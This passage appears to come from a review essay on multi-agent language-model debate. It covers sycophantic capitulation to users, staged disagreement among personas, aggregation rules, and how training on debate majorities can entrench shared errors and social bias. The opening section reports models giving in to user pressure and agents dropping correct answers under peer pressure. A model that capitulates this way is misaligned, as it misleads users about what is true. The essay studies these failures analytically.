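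These percentages are probably too low, because the coders had to count unclear cases as giving in. (The paper concludes the opposite.) The overall score is harder to trust. A reply can score above zero only if it marks the limits of its view. Claude did this in 11.6% of its second replies, yet its average score is 0.21 out of 1. Coders also have to decide what counts as a good reason. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that a standard based on published research would penalize a model for accepting an argument from lived experience, and they suggest scoring replies by several standards.

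The test involves one model and one user, but an agent in a debate faces similar pressure from its peers. A designer who wants to keep a minority view could record it before the discussion and require the final summary to include it, along with any reason the agent gave for dropping it.

### Objections and replies

Assigned voices may be only one model's stereotypes. An agent told to be a conservative or a Nigerian writes what its model associates with that label, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels hide differences among the people they describe. Survey-based personas add detail, and different models add different associations, but neither ensures that the portrayal is accurate. The Plurals paper recommends showing the results to members of the group being simulated, as its experiments did. Even then, people may like a proposal without thinking that the simulated discussion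 behind it represented them. Personas can also lower accuracy, so a designer needs a reason to use them.

Disagreement may also be staged. An agent told to oppose a policy will oppose it however weak the case against it is, and Qian found that agents can sound much more or less agreeable without changing their choices. A staged argument can still be useful, just as a defense lawyer's case is useful to a jury that knows the lawyer's job. But it misleads users who treat the number of agents on each side as a measure of public support. The AI Council has three evaluators for security only because of how the program turned personality settings into values, so its vote counts don't reflect how common any value is.

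Presenting several views on a factual question can do harm, because it may put a refuted claim beside a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues intend Overton pluralism for questions without an established correct answer. But their definition of "reasonable" also admits any answer that a significant part of the population supports, which could include a popular falsehood. They suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, although they note that current models struggle to do this. It would also help to separate facts from values. On rent control, for example, a system could use evidence to seek one answer about whether it reduces new construction, but keep several views on how to weigh the interests of current tenants against those of future ones.

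Someone must still decide, and a list of views doesn't choose a housing policy. Sorensen and colleagues discuss rules that combine the ratings of a "jury", whose members may be people or models of people. In one family of rules, the overall score for n jurors is

(average of j^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

Here j is a juror's rating, and α sets how much the rule cares about those who are worst off. At α = 0, the score is the ordinary average. As α grows, it approaches the lowest rating. (At α = 1, where the formula breaks down, the rule multiplies the ratings and takes the nth root.)

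Suppose three jurors rate one policy 9, 9 and 1 and another 6, 6 and 5. The first has the higher average (6.3 versus 5.7), but the second has the higher minimum (5 versus 1). The ratings are the same in both calculations, so the choice of α determines which policy wins. Making that choice openly lets people dispute it, which is harder when agents converge during a discussion. The calculation also assumes that one juror's 9 means the same as another's, which Sorensen and colleagues caution may not be true.

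## What happens when a model is trained on its own debates?

After training on the outcomes of their own debates, small models usually give more accurate single answers to math and science questions. The training rewards whatever most agents agreed on, including mistakes they share. Experiments with voting suggest that isolated mistakes do little harm, but that a bias affecting many questions could grow. No published work appears to have measured social bias after training on debates. Other methods train agents to judge conflicting answers, which avoids rewarding a wrong majority but requires questions with known answers.

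Developers train models on debates to save computation and to get labels. When three agents debate with one exchange, they have to write six answers and read each other's work for every question. If a model can learn to give the group's answer directly, developers need to run the debates only for training. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded responses more likely, usually needs people to provide correct answers or a program to check them. Training on debates uses the agents' agreement to decide which answers to reward instead.

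### Learning to prefer the majority's reasoning

In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model answer a question, read one another's responses and answer again. A program then found the most common final answer and sorted the responses into a majority and a minority group. In one sample debate, a car has used 4 gallons over 100 miles and has a 12-gallon tank. One agent correctly gives its range as 300 miles, but the other two say 48, so the correct response would go into the minority group.

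They compared four ways of learning from the two groups:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates the majority responses.
- In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes new responses and earns a reward of 1 for each one that reaches the majority's answer.
- In direct preference optimization (DPO), the model learns from pairs of one majority and one minority response.
- Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) uses the same two groups without pairing the responses.

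For each pair, DPO tries to increase

log(p₁/q₁) − log(p₂/q₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the model in training gives to the majority and minority responses, and q₁ and q₂ are those of the original model. The model can increase this difference by making the majority response more likely or the minority response less likely. Samanta and colleagues' training curves suggest that it mostly does the second. In the car example, it would learn to avoid the correct reasoning.

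DPO and KTO usually worked best. The table shows the percentage of single answers that were correct after DPO on debates and after two kinds of training on plain votes, which used only the agents' first answers.

| Model and test | Before training | Vote, GRPO | Vote, DPO | Debate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B, MATH | 9.4 | 27.4 | 11.7 | 26.1 |
| Llama-3B, MATH | 40.2 | 45.5 | 43.6 | 52.7 |
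| Phi-4B, MATH | 39.8 | 45.9 | 39.9 | 46.7 |
| Llama-8B, MATH | 36.0 | 43.5 | 39.7 | 53.1 |
| Qwen-2B, GSM8K | 26.4 | 50.9 | 42.3 | 50.2 |
| Llama-3B, GSM8K | 72.8 | 50.5 | 74.4 | 76.5 |
| Phi-4B, GSM8K | 76.4 | 81.2 | 82.3 | 83.7 |
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 67.8 | 54.3 | 80.7 | 86.0 |

With DPO, models trained on debates beat models trained on votes in all eight cases, by about 7.5 points on average. But each debate supplied six answers and each vote supplied only three. The first comparisons of debate and voting had the same kind of unequal budget. A vote among six answers might also have produced better labels.

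The gains also depend on a limit of 256 tokens per response, which cut off 82.8% of Qwen-2B's responses on MATH before training. Samanta and colleagues trained two models on three math datasets together, then retested them with a limit of 512 tokens.

| Model and test | Before training, 256 tokens | Gain | Before training, 512 tokens | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B, MATH | 10.4 | +12.2 | 32.8 | +15.6 |
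| Qwen-2B, GSM8K | 27.0 | +27.8 | 47.4 | +24.6 |
| Llama-3B, MATH | 32.0 | +21.2 | 60.8 | +6.4 |
| Llama-3B, GSM8K | 69.6 | +10.8 | 76.8 | −0.2 |

When the models are allowed longer answers, Qwen-2B's gains remain but most of Llama-3B's disappear, so Llama-3B had mainly learned to finish within the length limit. Samanta and colleagues estimate that avoiding cut-off answers explains none of Qwen-2B's gain on MATH. That is hard to believe, because allowing longer answers raised its score by 22.4 points on its own.

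### Replacing the group with one trained model

In *Debate, Train, Evolve*, Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) let agents debate for up to five rounds and ended each debate as soon as the agents agreed. The prompt told each agent to look for errors in its own answer, criticize two others, and change its answer only if it could add a new step of reasoning. From each debate, a program saved the question, the group's answer and a shortened version of the highest-scoring agent's reasoning. It kept steps that at least two agents had used or that introduced a new calculation.

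The model then trained on these records with GRPO. Its reward for a response was

2 × (matches the group's answer) + 0.5 × (correct format) + 0.5 × e^(−length/120)

The expressions in the first two brackets are 1 if true and 0 if false, and length is in tokens. A correctly formatted response of 120 tokens scores 2.68 if it matches the group and 0.68 if it doesn't. The trained model then replaced its earlier version in the next set of debates.

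The table shows average accuracy after one cycle for six models, four from the Qwen2.5 family (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) and two Llama models (3 and 8 billion).

| Test | One model, before | Debate among three agents | One model, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.8% | 83.0% | 83.8% |
| GSM-Plus (harder variants of GSM8K) | 57.6% | 64.1% | 66.5% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 80.2% | 83.3% | 83.3% |

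On average, a single answer from the trained model was at least as accurate as a debate. The exceptions include Qwen2.5-7B, whose accuracy on GSM8K fell from 90.7% to 88.3%. Srivastava and colleagues attribute the drop to shortcuts in its debates that didn't suit easier questions.

Training on math usually helped with other subjects, but some small models got worse at them. After training on GSM-Plus, Llama-3.2-3B scored 3.9 points lower on ARC-Challenge, and Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 2.3 points lower on CommonsenseQA. Models with at least 7 billion parameters never lost more than 0.2 points on a task they hadn't trained on.

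The study did not compare training on debates with training on plain votes, so the debates may not have been necessary. Adding questions on which the agents agreed before any debate raised accuracy on GSM-Plus by 4.4 points over training only on debated questions, but it also made the training set larger. Unlike Samanta and colleagues, this team found that GRPO worked better than DPO, perhaps because its GRPO reward also encouraged short, well-formatted responses.

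### When the majority is wrong

Suppose a model faces ten questions with two options each. It answers each of seven questions correctly 70% of the time, but a misconception lowers this to 30% on the other three. On average, it gets 7 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.3, or 5.8, questions right. Training it to always give the answer it originally favored raises its accuracy from 58% to 70%, because it now gets all seven right, but it also misses the other three every time. A later vote or debate among copies of the model can't correct those three because no copy gives the right answer.

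*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the majority's answer pushes a model toward certainty in the answer it already favors, whether or not that answer is correct. Majorities are also often wrong. In Samanta and colleagues' analysis of 742 problems, only 68.0% of majority responses were correct, compared with 28.1% of minority responses.

Yet training on correct answers instead of majority answers made little difference in many of their tests. With DPO, Llama-8B's debates reached 61.8% on MATH after training on correct answers and 60.8% after training on majority answers. On GSM8K, majority answers did slightly better, at 83.0% compared with 81.6%. Some other comparisons reflect unstable training more than the choice of answers. With KTO, for example, Llama-3B scored 15.8% on MATH after training on correct answers and 51.8% after majority answers.

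### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Research on training with plain votes suggests why wrong labels can do so little damage. The ten-question example treats each question separately, but real training combines many questions into each update of the model. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, estimate that a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, and the rest comes from other questions. A hundred equal errors have only about ten times the effect of one if they push the model in unrelated directions, but a hundred times the effect if they all push in the same direction.

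Wilson and colleagues tested this by reversing some of the rewards used to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They compared the direction of the resulting update with that of an update from correct rewards, where 1 means the same direction, 0 an unrelated one and −1 the opposite. With 20% of rewards reversed at random, the result was 1.01, which is 1 within the margin of error. When they reversed about 20% by a rule that rewarded short wrong responses and penalized long right ones, it fell to 0.29. With 31% reversed this way, it was −0.13, so training pushed the model slightly away from the right answers.

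If all agents confuse Virginia with West Virginia, they may mislabel a question about a song, but other questions can outweigh that error. Biases that affect many questions in the same way, such as a tendency to give men the technical tasks or a judge's preference for long answers, are the least likely to cancel out. Suppose a model picks the man 60% of the time when a man and a woman are equally suitable. A vote among three copies picks him 64.8% of the time. Training on those votes would teach the model to pick him more often, and this change would not show up in any accuracy score.

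Wrong labels also do more damage when a model trains repeatedly on the same questions. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) trained models on votes among 64 of their own answers. They classed a problem as degraded if the model could solve it at first but became less accurate on it. For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, 53.8% of problems were degraded and 0.2% were newly learned. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 0.8% and 0.4%. Llama's overall accuracy still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, so many of the declines must have been small or outweighed by large gains on other problems.

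*The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows that when two answers start almost equally likely, chance variation in the first few votes can put the weaker one ahead, and the reward then widens its lead. The researchers kept training on 1,792 multiple-choice questions after one answer to each had reached a probability of 95%, and no other answer overtook it.

### Diversity and social bias after training

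Repeated cycles of debate and training bring little improvement after the first. In Samanta and colleagues' tests, the accuracy of Llama-3B's debates on GSM8K rose from 65.6% to 72.0% after one cycle and 74.6% after two, then fell to 70.8% after three. In Srivastava and colleagues' experiments, the second cycle added at most 0.8 points and often lowered accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, lost 2.8 points on GSM-Plus. A lower sampling temperature reduced such losses.

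Training also makes copies of a model agree more often. Among Qwen-2B agents on GSM8K, the share of debates that ended unanimously rose from 13.4% to 43.4%, which includes agreement on wrong answers. When Llama-3B answered MathQA questions repeatedly with a generous token limit, the share of answers matching its most common one rose by 19.0 points, while accuracy rose by 15.8. Some of the added agreement may therefore have been on wrong answers, though these averages can't confirm it. Correct answers didn't become rarer overall, and on MATH the chance of getting at least one in 20 attempts rose by up to 22.4 points, partly because more responses fit within the token limit.

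Wilson and colleagues' experiment with plain votes suggests more clearly that variety is lost. Training Qwen3-4B-Base on votes raised the accuracy of single answers on MATH-500 by 23.7 points, almost as much as training on correct answers (26.2). But the accuracy of a vote among 64 answers rose only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 after training on correct answers. The model had mostly learned to give on its first try the answer it would have reached by voting. *Learning from Consensus and Disagreement* (2026) reports that training on consensus alone helped early but then led to the largest late decline among the methods tested. The decline was smaller when training also used information from disagreeing answers.

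Neither debate-training method was tested for social bias. Samanta and colleagues say their method may amplify existing biases, but their benchmarks cover only math, science and everyday knowledge. Researchers could give models a task such as Okawa's choice between Jane and John before and after training. They could also test a version trained on plain votes to isolate the effect of debate.

### Training agents to weigh their peers

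Prompts alone don't reliably teach agents when to resist their peers. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), telling agents that they would earn a payoff for correct answers did not significantly reduce harmful answer changes and in many cases increased them. Samanta and colleagues show agents their peers' reasoning during training but reward them for ending on the majority answer, which could also teach them to adopt that answer when it is wrong.

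*Learning from Self-Debate* describes training that rewards correct answers instead. The model writes eight solutions to a math problem, and a program picks one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common. The model reads both in random order and answers again. The reward is +1 if the new answer is correct and −1 if it isn't, regardless of which answer was more common. The model also trains on its first solutions.

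The table compares this with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems. Five agents answered and then exchanged answers once. The figures are average accuracy on four sets of math problems.

| Model | Ordinary training: vote | Ordinary training: debate | Self-debate training: vote | Self-debate training: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8% | 33.6% | 34.1% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 52.8% | 52.9% | 54.2% | 57.7% |
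| Qwen3-8B-Base | 54.2% | 53.6% | 56.7% | 61.6% |

Self-debate training turned debate from slightly harmful to clearly helpful for Qwen3-8B-Base, compared with a vote on the agents' first answers. But the debate used ten answers, while the vote used five. The same trained model reached 65.0% with votes of 32 answers on three of the test sets and four on the other. The results show that agents can learn to use their peers' answers better, but not that debate is the best use of the extra computation. Self-debate training also used more responses per problem than ordinary training, which may account for part of the gain.

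Other researchers train a program to control what agents read. In *Beyond Solo and Consistency* (2026), the program decides whether to keep or cut each link between agents. With five agents and the reward scale set to 1, it earns 2 points for a correction, loses 2 for a harmful change, and loses 0.25 for a wrong answer that stays wrong. If an agent is already right, cutting the link earns 1 point. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) describes a similar program that chooses each agent's peers based partly on how uncertain the agents are.

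Rewarding a model for corrections requires an answer key during training, so developers can do this for math problems but not for deciding which of two equally suitable people should get a job.
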